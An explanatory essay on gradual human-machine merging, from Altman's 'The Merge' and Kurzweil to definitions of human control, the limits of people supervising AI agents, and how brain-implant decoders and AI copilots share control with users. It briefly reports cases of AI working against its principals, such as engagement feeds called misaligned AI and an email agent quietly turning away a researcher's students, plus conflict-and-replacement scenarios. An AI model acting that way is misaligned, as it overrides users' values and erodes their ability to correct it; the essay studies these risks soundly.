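# Gradual merging of humans and machines, and whether the human part stays in charge

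## What merging means and why people want it

In writing about artificial intelligence, merging means a lasting connection between a person and a machine in which both contribute to the same thinking and acting. Some technologists expect it to come through brain implants. Others think it is already happening as people habitually hand more of their mental work to software. Most of them expect a slow process in which no one makes a single decision to become part machine.

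Suppose a woman starts using one new mental aid each year from the age of thirty. The first keeps her calendar. The next few draft her letters, summarise what she would otherwise have read, and pay her bills. In her forties she gets an implant that lets her ask the machine questions without typing, and later another that gives her the answers more as hunches than as sentences. She thinks about every step beforehand, approves it, and is glad of it afterwards. At sixty she lives much as she always did, except that the machine does nearly all the thinking, which raises the question of whether she is still in charge.

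One could say the woman is still in charge, since nothing happened without her agreement. But when she agreed to the twentieth aid, nineteen others were helping her decide, and by the thirtieth it is hard to say how much of the agreeing was hers. It seems too quick, though, to say that the machine has been in charge for years, because a director can run a firm without doing any of its work. Much of the disagreement about merging depends on how people fill in the details of a case like this. In what follows, the merged system is the woman and her machines together, the human part is the woman, and the machine part is everything she has added.

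### Four degrees of coupling

The loosest coupling is consultation, in which a person asks a machine something, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. This is a form of cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the brain to do mental work the brain would otherwise do, and people did it long before computers. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argued in early 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* that writing was an early fusion of people with their tools. He thinks long chains of cause and effect must have been very hard to work out before people could see their thoughts on a page. If he is right, offloading can improve people's thinking as well as save them effort.

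The next stage is delegation to an agent, a program that plans and carries out a multi-step task. The person supplies a goal and sees a result, but the agent makes most of the small decisions in between without her.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Some are implants and some sit outside the skull. Agreeing to a device that reads signals is rather different from agreeing to one that sends them. The first has to infer what the person wants, while the second can put something into her perception or thinking before she can consider it.

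The tightest form of merging, an exocortex, is still hypothetical. It would be an artificial extension of the brain, as closely integrated with it as the brain's own regions are with one another. A person would use it without having to query it, just as she now sees without having to query her visual cortex.

In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Naomi Bashkansky (2026) describes a working life that moves most of the way along this range. She left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain signals, recorded from outside the skull, into text. In her vignette for 2027, she wears a headband while looking over charts that a coding agent has made. She feels vaguely confused by the labels and annoyed by a paragraph. Conduit's model turns those reactions into written instructions and sends them to the agent every ten seconds, without her pressing anything.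 Then she makes coffee and thinks briefly about lunch the next day with a job candidate, and the agent decides that one of the charts should be updated before she shows it off. By 2030, the encoded signals go straight to the AI with no text in between, and she finds it irritating to work without the band. By 2035, the AI feels like "a sixth sense and another limb".

Bashkansky presents this scenario as optimistic but highly plausible. In the coffee scene, she had a passing thought about lunch and the machine chose to redo the chart, which she would very likely have approved if asked. The 2030 version also removes the written instructions, which in 2027 she could at least have gone back and read.

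The four degrees describe how closely a person is joined to a machine, not how much control the person gives up. A paralysed man who moves a cursor with an implant may choose every move himself, while someone who only types questions into a chatbot may do whatever it recommends.

### From partnership to a single mind

The idea predates most of the technology. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed coupling people and computers as closely as the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, converting other people's figures into comparable form and plotting graphs. His choice of what to work on also depended, to an embarrassing degree, on what was clerically feasible. He wanted machines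 to take over the clerical work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

Licklider qualified that division of labour. People would set the goals, he wrote, "at least in the early years", and he expected the two contributions to blend so thoroughly in many operations that nobody could neatly separate them. He had already seen partnerships go wrong in some large control systems of the 1950s, where designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short. The remaining operators were there mainly to help the machine, by doing whatever had proved infeasible to automate. He refused to call such systems symbiotic and suggested the name "humanly extended machines" instead. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the fruitful partnership before then would last fifteen years, though he added that the figure "may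 be 10 or 500".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* forecast human-level AI around 2029 and an effective merger of people and computers around 2045. In a 2019 talk at the technology summit COSM, he said that during the 2030s people would connect the top layer of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to computers in the cloud, making their intelligence part biological and part non-biological. Publishers Weekly's review of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes him on interfaces that add layers of "virtual neurons" to the neocortex. He told Science Friday the same year that he was keeping the 2045 date.

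Licklider's human and computer remain two organisms, so one can ask which of them sets the goals. Kurzweil envisions one enlarged mind, so one has to ask which part of it sets the goals, and that is much harder to observe.

### Altman's essay

The account of merging that people in the AI industry quote most often is *The Merge*, a short 2017 blog post by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive. Altman writes that people in Silicon Valley discuss what year humans and machines will merge, and that most guesses fall between 2025 and 2075. He thinks the question is slightly wrong because the merge has already started. In his view, it is hard to notice because it is gradual.

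He argues that unless humanity destroys itself first, superhuman AI will happen, and so will genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces, because science eventually does whatever physics allows. He says this "probably cannot be stopped." Once two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. He thinks a merge is probably the best case, because it would be better to have one team whose members all care about one another's well-being. Otherwise humans will serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do.) The merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

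Altman's argument depends mostly on the step about conflict, which he covers in a single sentence. That step assumes that machines will want dominance, which depends on how people build them. The next step also has a gap. A team whose members care about one another would be a good outcome, but the essay doesn't explain why coupling a person to a machine would make them care. Two parties with opposed aims may still have opposed aims after they are wired together. And friendship with a chatbot, one of his two examples, leaves the person and the chatbot as separate as before.

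The Foundation for American Innovation's critical essay *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) credits Altman with setting a standard that many now embrace. It objects to the mood in which people who believe they cannot beat the growth of technology conclude that they must join it and like it. That is a fair description of the rhetoric, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong.

The 2017 essay's evidence that the merge has begun is odd for anyone asking who would be in charge, because in every example the machine directs the human. Our phones "control us", Altman writes, social media feeds determine how we feel, and search engines decide what we think. He adds that no one person understands the algorithms any longer. If this is what merging looks like in its first few years, the human part started out as the follower. Altman is exaggerating for effect, and the only case he reports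 in any detail is his own bad addiction to the internet, which lasted until he made a real effort to fight it. That suggests a person could still take back control, or at least that he could in 2017.

Eight years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman returned to the same example. He calls social media feeds misaligned AI, meaning AI that works against what people want over the long term, because the feeds exploit something in the brain that overrides long-term preferences. He does not connect the two passages, but together they imply that the merge has started and that an early part of it was misaligned.

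### Why people want it

People give at least four reasons for merging, and advocates often slide from one to another.

The most concrete reason for merging is medical repair. The journalist Ashlee Vance, in *The Merge*, a magazine story that shares Altman's title, follows Noland Arbaugh, who has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. For eight years he used a computer by tapping its screen with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, so that he could move a cursor by intending to. The repair succeeds if the cursor goes where Arbaugh wants it. Enhancement has no such test, because nobody has had the new ability before. Companies nonetheless expect repair to lead to enhancement. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of the start-up Merge Labs, says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and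 Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum".

Others want to keep pace with AI. Ball thinks that augmenting the brain is likely the only way people will keep up with the flood of information and invention that AI will release, and that humans may lose their primacy if they do not try. He worries most about whether anyone will be able to decline. He hopes so, but doubts that market forces alone will allow it. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes entrepreneurs and investors who expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. If the colleagues of the woman with thirty aids are all adding one a year, her yearly approval is weaker evidence of what she wants.

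Altman's reason for merging is to avoid a conflict with AI. Musk gave the same reason in 2017, when he said that with a tight enough symbiosis the AI would not be "other" at all. Unlike the first two reasons, this one depends on many people merging, because one person's implant can benefit that person but does nothing to prevent such a conflict.

Another motive is the hope of living longer. Kurzweil suggests that people may one day be able to transfer their memories and personality to a digital medium. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and he signed up with a company, Nectome, to have it done when he dies (Torres, 2026, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*). Of the four motives, this one depends most directly on the same person still existing afterward, which the philosopher Susan Schneider doubts would happen.

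### What advocates say now

In 2025 Altman still believed that "the merge happens slowly". He thought true high-bandwidth BCIs might arrive within a decade, and that at least some people would probably decide to "plug in" while many others lived much as before. In January 2026 he became a co-founder of Merge Labs, which raised $252 million to read the brain with ultrasound, helped by proteins that make the activity of neurons easier to detect. The company plans to start with patients and eventually reach as many people as possible. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that he had come to see such a device as being as important as human-level AI. OpenAI invested in the company. Its announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), presents BCIs as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI, and adds that BCIs will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy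 signals.

Over the same year Altman's public statements moved towards supporting human control. In May he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to augment people, not entities to replace them. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that in August he told an interviewer that people should "deeply control the future" and that society and the model "will evolve together". On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future.

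That is far from "probably cannot be stopped". If laboratories can agree on a ceiling, the conflict that the merge was supposed to avert looks less certain, and so does the need for the merge. But the ceiling is set relative to human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that it could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. If "human abilities" came to include what people can do with a BCI connected to an AI, each improvement in the machine part would count as human growth and permit a further improvement in the machine. Whether the ceiling still protected anyone would then depend on whether the human part was in charge.

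### Three things that could end

Torres finds Altman's reassurance hard to believe. Uploaded people would have no bodies, could share memories at will, and would differ so much from biological humans that they would amount to a new species. On this view merging is replacement under a kinder name. Altman could reply that he proposed the merge precisely as the alternative to fading away. They are partly talking past each other, because "replacement" can mean the end of at least three things. (Torres's argument also starts from full uploading, and has much less force against a headband.)

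One possibility is that the woman in the example stops existing at some point, even though something with her memories and manners carries on and nobody around her notices.

She could also lose her values. She might survive, the same woman by any reasonable standard, and find at sixty that what she cares about came mostly from the machine. The reverse is also possible, since a machine that faithfully carried out a dead woman's wishes would preserve her values but not her.

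The last is the end of human power, which concerns society rather than a single person. People could remain themselves and keep their values in a world where their choices no longer affect much. Torres asks who will own the computers that digital minds run on, and who will be allowed to merge at all. Even if merging went perfectly for a few thousand rich people and left their characters and values intact, everyone else could still end up with no say.

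## What it would mean for the human part to be in charge

At sixty, the woman with thirty mental aids has approved every one of them, and her machines do nearly all of her thinking. Judging whether she is still in charge requires a test, and the most obvious tests fail even in ordinary cases without implants or AI.

### Five things that are easy to mistake for it

Machines have done most of the computing for years, but that doesn't necessarily put them in charge. A boiler produces all the heat in a house, yet the house ends up as warm as the person who set the thermostat wanted. The sociologist Max Weber made much the same point about people in *Bureaucracy*. Some socialists thought that workers had power because the economy could not do without them, and Weber answered that slave economies could not do without slaves either. So a machine part could do 99 per cent of the computing and have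 no power. But a boiler is unusually easy to control, because anyone can tell whether a house is warm, and a machine part that is harder to check could have a great deal of power.

A person in charge need not cause each action either. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* discusses a case the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in 1978. A driver coasting downhill never touches the controls because he is happy enough with the car's speed and direction. Frankfurt thinks the car is still under his guidance, because he is prepared to intervene and could do so fairly effectively. In the same way, the woman can be in charge of bills she never looks at. Someone can also cause every action without controlling any of them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) mentions an operator whose whole task is to press a button, by reflex, when a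 light goes on.

Being in charge takes more than a veto, such as a driver's ability to brake. Frederick the Great had a veto over everything his officials did, but according to Weber, they ignored his angry decrees abolishing serfdom as the passing ideas of a dilettante. Weber thought that every ruler is an amateur beside trained officials, and that an absolute monarch is in one way worse off than a constitutional king, who can learn something from public criticism of his ministers. The absolute monarch depends on the officials themselves for his information. A king can still be in charge of capable ministers if they pursue his aims and he can tell whether they are doing so.

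A veto can also fail even when everyone would obey it. Suppose a hospital gives its night porter the right to stop any operation. He would not know which ones to stop. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements like this, where a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. The porter has only authority, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists other things an overseer needs in order to act, including the relevant skill, the willingness to step in and a correct understanding of the situation.

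Feeling in control is even weaker evidence of being in control. Psychologists have found that adults can feel they caused an action when they did not. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found something similar in people who supervise AI. They gave 36 people short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. People fixed the defect in only 28 of these 71 tasks. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they didn't fix it, they still rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Yet in 65 of the 71 tasks they had done some checking beyond what the experiment required. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes, so people may be more careful when it matters, but carelessness alone doesn't explain why they were so sure.

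The woman agreed to every aid, but her consent does not guarantee that she stays in charge of what the aids do. A man who freely chooses to get drunk, knowing that he will drive home, is responsible for the crash even though he was not in control of the car. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes an AI agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running, and contrasts it with a power of attorney, which people grant in writing, to a named person, within limits, and in a form they can take back. According to the paper, control handed to an agent today has none of those features. That is too sweeping for a personal assistant, which its owner can usually switch off. But the right to switch it off becomes less useful to the woman each year if she is forgetting how to do what it does.

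Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ask whether people can understand the decisions that a public body delegates to AI, whether they can reverse the delegation, and whether they can challenge the results. Everybody could have voted for a system and still be unable to do any of these things.

### A working definition

The human part of a merged system is in charge when the system acts according to the person's values, would act differently if her values were different, and she can notice and correct any departure from them.

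A match with her values isn't enough to put her in charge, because it can be luck. Say the woman's assistant gives a tenth of her income to famine relief because its maker set it up that way, and she happens to think famine relief is the best cause. Her money goes where she wants, and her bank statements would look the same if she were directing it. But she isn't, because the money would still go to famine relief if she came to prefer cancer research.

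Suppose the assistant does respond to her, and moves the money when her views change. She could still have no way of finding out if it stopped responding. An update might break something, or the assistant might treat a remark she made in a bad mood as a settled opinion. This is why the definition includes correction.

A person is in charge of a machine only if she can correct it, even if it follows her values perfectly, would keep following them however they changed, and so never needs correcting. Without that ability she is well served but not in charge, like a child whose trust is managed by an excellent trustee. This is partly a choice of words, but the requirement also has a practical reason. If she had no ability to spot departures from her values, she could not tell a perfect machine from one that had stopped being perfect.

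A person can be in charge to different degrees in different parts of life. The woman may be fully in charge of her calendar and hardly at all of her investments. Being in charge also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a cruel person in charge of a merged system will use it cruelly. The definition has a gap because it takes her values as given. If the machine slowly changed what she cared about and then served the new values faithfully, she would still count as being in charge.

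### Meaningful human control

Philosophers working on autonomous weapons have developed a similar definition. By the mid-2010s many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply one, starting from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia fails the first condition, while brainwashing may meet it but fails the second because the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then let the process include machines as well as brains, citing philosophers who think that minds themselves extend into tools. Their account therefore fits merged systems well, though they wrote it for drones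 and self-driving cars.

Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts. They take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. Their clearest example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It labelled new pictures correctly, but by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in the pictures it had learned from were standing in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The famine-relief assistant has the same fault, because its results are right but depend on the wrong thing.

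So requiring that conduct follow the woman's values, and that it would change if they did, amounts to the tracking condition with her values in place of moral reasons. The account's other condition, tracing, requires at least one human who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

The two accounts differ on whose reasons count. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can be under meaningful human control when it tracks the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and not those of the person using it. This is sensible for a self-driving car, which should obey the speed limit even if its passenger is late. For an implant, the result would be odd. If the woman's conduct followed the wishes of the company that made her implant, and someone at the company understood this and accepted responsibility, the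 merged system would count as under human control, even though she is the human who should be in control.

They also differ in timing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracing with the drunk driver, whose responsibility traces back to the moment he chose to drink. Besides someone to blame, they want people in the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes in advance. But those people may have finished their work before the system starts running, whereas to be in charge, the woman must be able to correct her machines now.

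### When the person's values are unsettled

All of this assumes that the woman has values for a machine to follow. Often she will have several that conflict, or none yet about the question at hand.

Her values are better defined as what she would endorse after thinking it over than as whatever she chooses in the moment. Altman's phone gave him what he desired during his addiction to the internet, yet he fought the addiction, so he must have cared about something that his clicks did not show. Thinking it over does not always produce an answer, though, and the answer may change from day to day. A machine might try to work out what she would conclude and act on that, but even if it were right, it would be doing her reflecting for her.

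In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a decent reason, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But most of the people it turns away are her own students, who tend to ask at short notice. She cares a great deal about supervising them and would be dismayed by the pattern, which she could not have seen from any single refusal. They conclude that a system can respond well to the immediate reasons for each action and still ignore the broader plans and commitments behind them.

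Her commitments can also conflict. A student urgently needs her on the day her funder expects a report, and she has never had to rank the two. Baum and colleagues don't think anyone could write down a complete ranking in advance. They propose that she write down what she can, including when the agent must hand a decision back to her, and that she check what it did and revise the document as she goes.

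Something like this seems right for unsettled values generally. The machine should do as she thinks where she has made up her mind, but where she hasn't, she is in charge only if it leaves the matter open for her. An agent that quietly favoured the funder a few hundred times would have settled the question without anyone deciding it. An assistant that referred every hesitation back to her would be useless, though, so it would need to make small, reversible choices by itself. Even when it did ask her, the way it put the question could tilt her answer.

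Baum and colleagues differ on one point, in that they would have the agent follow norms that bind her through her job, such as confidentiality, whether or not those norms motivate her. That makes sense if the aim is to establish who is responsible, but including it in a definition of being in charge would make her employer partly in charge.

### Tight coupling and weak control

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) sorts combinations of humans and AI along three scales: the complexity of the AI, the depth of the exchange between human and machine, and human feedback control. Depth covers how rich, fast and lasting the flow of information is. Human feedback control is the person's ability to monitor the interaction and restrain it.

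Solé and colleagues get three classes of hybrid from this. In instrumental hybrids, the AI is simple, little passes between the two sides, and the human keeps firm control, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. Co-operative hybrids pair a human with a capable AI, but the exchange stays fairly light. The standard example is a person using a language model as a collaborator, and the partnership lasts only as long as the two sides' goals overlap. In integrated hybrids, the exchange is so deep that perception and decision-making are spread across both sides. They include both future brain-computer interfaces and people very tightly coupled to a language model in this class, so integration in their scheme doesn't require surgery.

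Integrated hybrids divide according to how much control the human keeps. If the person can still monitor and constrain the whole, tight coupling is an advantage because corrections take effect quickly. If she can't, the result is what Solé and colleagues call a "humanbot", in which the same fast connection feeds mistakes back into the system and amplifies them. For example, a lonely man might tell a chatbot that his neighbour is watching him. The chatbot agrees, he returns the next night more certain, and it agrees again. Solé and colleagues list isolation, emotional imbalance, cognitive impairment and over-attachment to an AI that keeps giving positive reinforcement as possible causes, and add that it can happen to people of good intelligence. They consider integrated hybrids both the most fragile kind and the kind with the most room to grow.

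Solé and colleagues map possibilities, but they do not measure how often humanbots occur or how much control a person can lose before errors start to grow. The map is also described a little inconsistently. The text gives human feedback control as one of the scales, while the diagram's caption gives human cognitive complexity instead, and the two differ in the case of a clever person who loses control. The basic idea still holds that how closely a person is joined to a machine is separate from how well she can correct it, and that the closer the join, the more damage a lack of correction does.

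### Checking 20 decisions out of 2,000

To see how much one person can correct, suppose the woman's assistant makes 2,000 small decisions a day, and 1 per cent of them, or 20, go against her wishes. Suppose she reads 20 decisions at random each evening and recognises every bad one she sees. The chance that all 20 are fine is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent, so she has about an 18 per cent chance of catching at least one bad decision. Over thirty days she reads 600 decisions, and that chance rises to 99.8 per cent.

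This is encouraging, given that she reads only one decision in a hundred. She will catch about six of the 600 bad decisions the assistant makes that month, but six may be enough if she can see what they have in common and change the instruction behind them.

The result depends on her recognising a bad decision when she reads it. If she recognises only 40 per cent of them, the chance of catching at least one in thirty days falls to about 91 per cent. In this calculation, doubling either the share she recognises or the number of decisions she reads brings the chance back above 99 per cent. But if all the bad decisions are of a kind she cannot judge, such as the tax treatment of a pension, she will catch none, even if she reads all 2,000 decisions every day for thirty years.

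Real cases probably look more like this than like a steady 40 per cent. In the programming experiment, the share of hidden defects that people fixed ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also warns that AI systems make errors in patterns that people do not detect by reviewing outputs. The woman's diligence would make the pattern worse, because she corrects the kinds of mistake she can recognise, and after a year the mistakes that remain are mostly kinds she can't. By then she finds nothing in her evening checks, and she can't tell whether that is because nothing is wrong.

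This is why competence matters more than the share of decisions she checks. Dissanayake and colleagues have some direct evidence for it. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People also improved between the first half of the session and the second, from 28 per cent of defects fixed to 51 per cent, without checking any more often. Their checks were better aimed, and they understood more of what they saw. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would never have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should have come to zero. (Participants had seen their earlier results by then, and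 some said that this had made them suspicious.)

Even someone who knows the subject can miss a problem if she reviews decisions one at a time. The research head whose agent turned away her students could read 20 refusals every evening, understand each one, and approve them all. A monthly count of whom the agent had turned away would quickly show her the problem, but she would have to think to ask for it.

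## Implants that read the brain, and how much of the action comes from the person

Someone who delegates to an agent knows roughly what she asked for, so she can compare it with what she got. With a BCI, the request itself is partly the machine's work, because software has to infer it from electrical activity in the brain. The machine can therefore depart from what she wants before it has carried out a single instruction. But engineers build these systems in stages, and at each stage one can ask what came from the brain and what the machine added. (Some implants also stimulate the brain and can change a person's mood or motives, which is a separate problem from reading it.)

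### From electrode to output

Say a paralysed man wants to move a cursor to the left. He tries to move his hand left, and neurons in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, change how often they fire. Electrodes detect this change. Neuralink's implant has over 1,000 electrodes on threads finer than a human hair, according to NIHR UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Other systems record from the scalp using electroencephalography (EEG), which needs no surgery but gives a much blurrier signal. The electrodes only record brain activity, but their position limits what information the rest of the system gets. In the motor cortex, they mostly detect the attempt to move and reveal little about the reasons for it.

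Software then reduces the raw voltages to features, such as the number of times neurons near each electrode fired in the last fiftieth of a second. This step discards information but adds hardly any.

The machine starts to contribute at the decoder, which turns the features into an estimate of what the man intends. Researchers train the decoder by telling him what to attempt and recording his brain activity. Many decoders include a Kalman filter, which assumes that movement is fairly smooth and combines the latest signals with a prediction from the moment before. The noisier the signals, the more the filter relies on its prediction. A decoder can produce only the outputs that its designers gave it. If those outputs are four directions, the cursor may drift in one of them even when the man is thinking about something else.

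Software can contribute more to an action without reducing the person's contribution. A few weeks after Noland Arbaugh's operation, some of the threads slipped out of his brain and his cursor control got worse. Neuralink rewrote the software to get more out of the remaining electrodes, and he ended up faster than before, with the cursor following his intentions better even though the software was doing more. In October 2026 Neuralink reported that training on 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings had kept its decoders working for weeks without recalibration, which looks like a similar improvement.

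The next component, a language model or a program that predicts goals, adds information that did not come from the man's brain at that moment, such as which words usually follow one another or which objects people tend to reach for. The output stage can add more. A synthetic voice needs a tone, and an AI agent given a one-line request has to choose every step of carrying it out.

Last, the user sees the result and can correct it, though the machine may contribute here too. On the phone keyboard that Neuralink built in October for one of its speech participants, the software lists a few likely alternatives when the decoder gets a word wrong. He picks one, which is much quicker than spelling the word out.

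### How a language model can overrule the brain

Suppose a man who can no longer speak tries to say "I feel bitter". "Bitter" and "better" need similar mouth movements, so their brain signals are hard to tell apart. This time the signals favour "bitter" by 3 to 1. The system's language model, trained on other people's text, favours "better" after "I feel" by 9 to 1. The system multiplies the odds, which gives 9 × 1/3, or 3 to 1, on "better", a probability of 75 per cent. If the system always prints the more likely word, it prints "better".

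That could be the right policy. If the man says "better" nine times as often as "bitter", the system will be right in three out of four cases like this one, and without the language model it would be wrong in three out of four. But the 9 to 1 ratio comes from other people. If he has had a terrible month and is equally likely to say either word, the system should have followed the signal, and it will be wrong in three out of four cases. Its mistakes will also all make him sound more like other people.

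He can still override it by repeating the word. If the noise is different on the second attempt and the signals again favour "bitter" by 3 to 1, the combined evidence from his brain is 9 to 1 and the two words are equally likely. A third such attempt makes it 27 to 1, and "bitter" becomes the more likely word, at 75 per cent. So he has to try the unexpected word three times before the system prints it, whereas the expected word would have got through on the first attempt. This assumes that the errors are independent. If the decoder has learned his "i" badly, repetition won't help and he needs another way to correct it, such as spelling.

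### Speech with and without a language model

A trial at the University of California, Davis, allows a rough comparison of speech decoding with and without this help. In July 2023, the neurosurgeon David Brandman implanted four small arrays with a total of 256 electrodes in a speech area of the brain of a man with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. "We're really detecting their attempt to move their muscles and talk," the neuroscientist Sergey Stavisky told Yehya, who reported on the trial for the university.

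In the first version of the system, the decoder estimated which phonemes, or basic speech sounds, the man was attempting. Language models then found the most likely words, and a synthetic version of his old voice read them out. Card and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 that the system got 97.5 per cent of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000, at about 32 words a minute. The man saw the words on a screen as he tried to say them, and could mark a finished sentence as wrong.

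The same group's later system turns brain activity directly into sound, without a language model to correct the words. According to Neurotech Reports, it has no detectable delay. The researchers compare the earlier system to text messaging, but with this one the man could change his intonation and sing simple melodies. Listeners understood only about 60 per cent of the words, compared with 4 per cent when he spoke without the device.

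The gap between the two percentages suggests that a good deal of the accuracy of today's speech implants comes from knowledge of English rather than from the brain, though the percentages come from different tests and so don't measure the language model's contribution exactly. The man gave up some control over his speech to get that accuracy. With the language model, people understood him, but he couldn't hum, invent a word or stress one word over another to change the meaning. Without it, he could do these things but had to repeat himself more. He could correct both systems, and without the language model he did so as any speaker does, by hearing the mistake and trying again.

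### Sharing control of a cursor or an arm

For movement, the usual arrangement is shared control, in which the output combines the person's command with the machine's own guess at the goal. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

output = (1 − w) × person's command + w × machine's command

The weight, w, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the machine adds nothing, and at 1 the person's command has no effect. Suppose the person steers left at 3 centimetres a second and the machine steers right at 2. When w is 0.2, the cursor goes left at 2 centimetres a second. At 0.6 it stops, and at 0.8 it goes right at 1 centimetre a second.

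If the person and the machine can push equally hard, the person can win any direct disagreement when w is below a half, but none when w is above a half and the machine pushes at full strength. In many designs, w rises with the machine's confidence in its estimate of the goal. That works well when the goal is one the machine can recognize. A user who wants something else, such as to push a cup aside rather than pick it up, may have the least control when the machine's confidence in the wrong goal is highest.

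*A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes levels of shared control that range from showing the user what a device's sensors have detected to semi-autonomous operation. Emergency stops and obstacle avoidance are among the common uses. A wheelchair that stops before hitting a wall takes control from its user, but only to prevent something that almost nobody wants. In other systems, the brain signal only triggers a pre-programmed routine, which then carries out the action. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that such takeovers can outperform direct control, but that users still preferred to have more control.

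Jonathan Kao's group at UCLA ran one of the clearest tests of an AI "copilot", reported in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee and colleagues, 2025). Three healthy people and one person with paralysed legs took part, all wearing EEG caps. In the cursor task, they had to move a cursor to the correct one of eight targets around a circle and hold it there for half a second. With the copilot, the healthy participants hit targets at 2.1 times their earlier rate and the paralysed participant at 3.9 times, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. These are large gains, but picking one of eight targets takes only three bits of information, equivalent to the answers to three yes-or-no questions. When there are so few possible goals, a machine can help a lot even with very weak evidence of which one the person wants.

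In the second task, participants steered a robotic arm over a table with four blocks and four crosses. A camera and a vision model located them. When the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of one, the copilot took over and picked up or put down the block. In the formula, w jumped from 0 to 1 at that distance. The blocks were at least 12 centimetres apart, so the person still had to steer to the right one, while the machine handled the fine movements needed to grasp it.

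When moving a single block, the paralysed participant succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. The healthy participants' combined successes rose from 25 to 63 out of 80 attempts. In a longer task, moving all four blocks in a set order, the paralysed participant reached 93 per cent with the copilot and couldn't complete the task without it.

The longer task probably went so much better partly because the participant could pick up a misplaced block and move it, whereas an attempt at the single-block task ended as soon as they put the block down anywhere, right or wrong. So some of the 93 per cent probably reflects the participant's ability to correct errors, including the machine's, although the longer task also gave them more time.

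In four of that participant's seven runs, the copilot also considered which block the user seemed to be heading for. In those runs it picked up one wrong block and twice failed to put a block down where it should have. In the other three runs it went only by distance. This simpler rule involved less guessing about the user's intentions and made the copilot easier to predict, and predictability probably matters as much for control as the quality of the guess.

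Everyone in the study could override the copilot by steering elsewhere, but nobody could refuse a grasp once the arm was within the 2.54-centimetre range. The evidence about paralysed users comes from one person. Lee and colleagues tried two others with spinal injuries for a day each and did not continue, because attempted leg movements barely changed their EEG. With people like them, a copilot would have had almost no signal to follow. It could still have moved the blocks, but their part in the action would have been close to zero.

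### Why users may not notice the help

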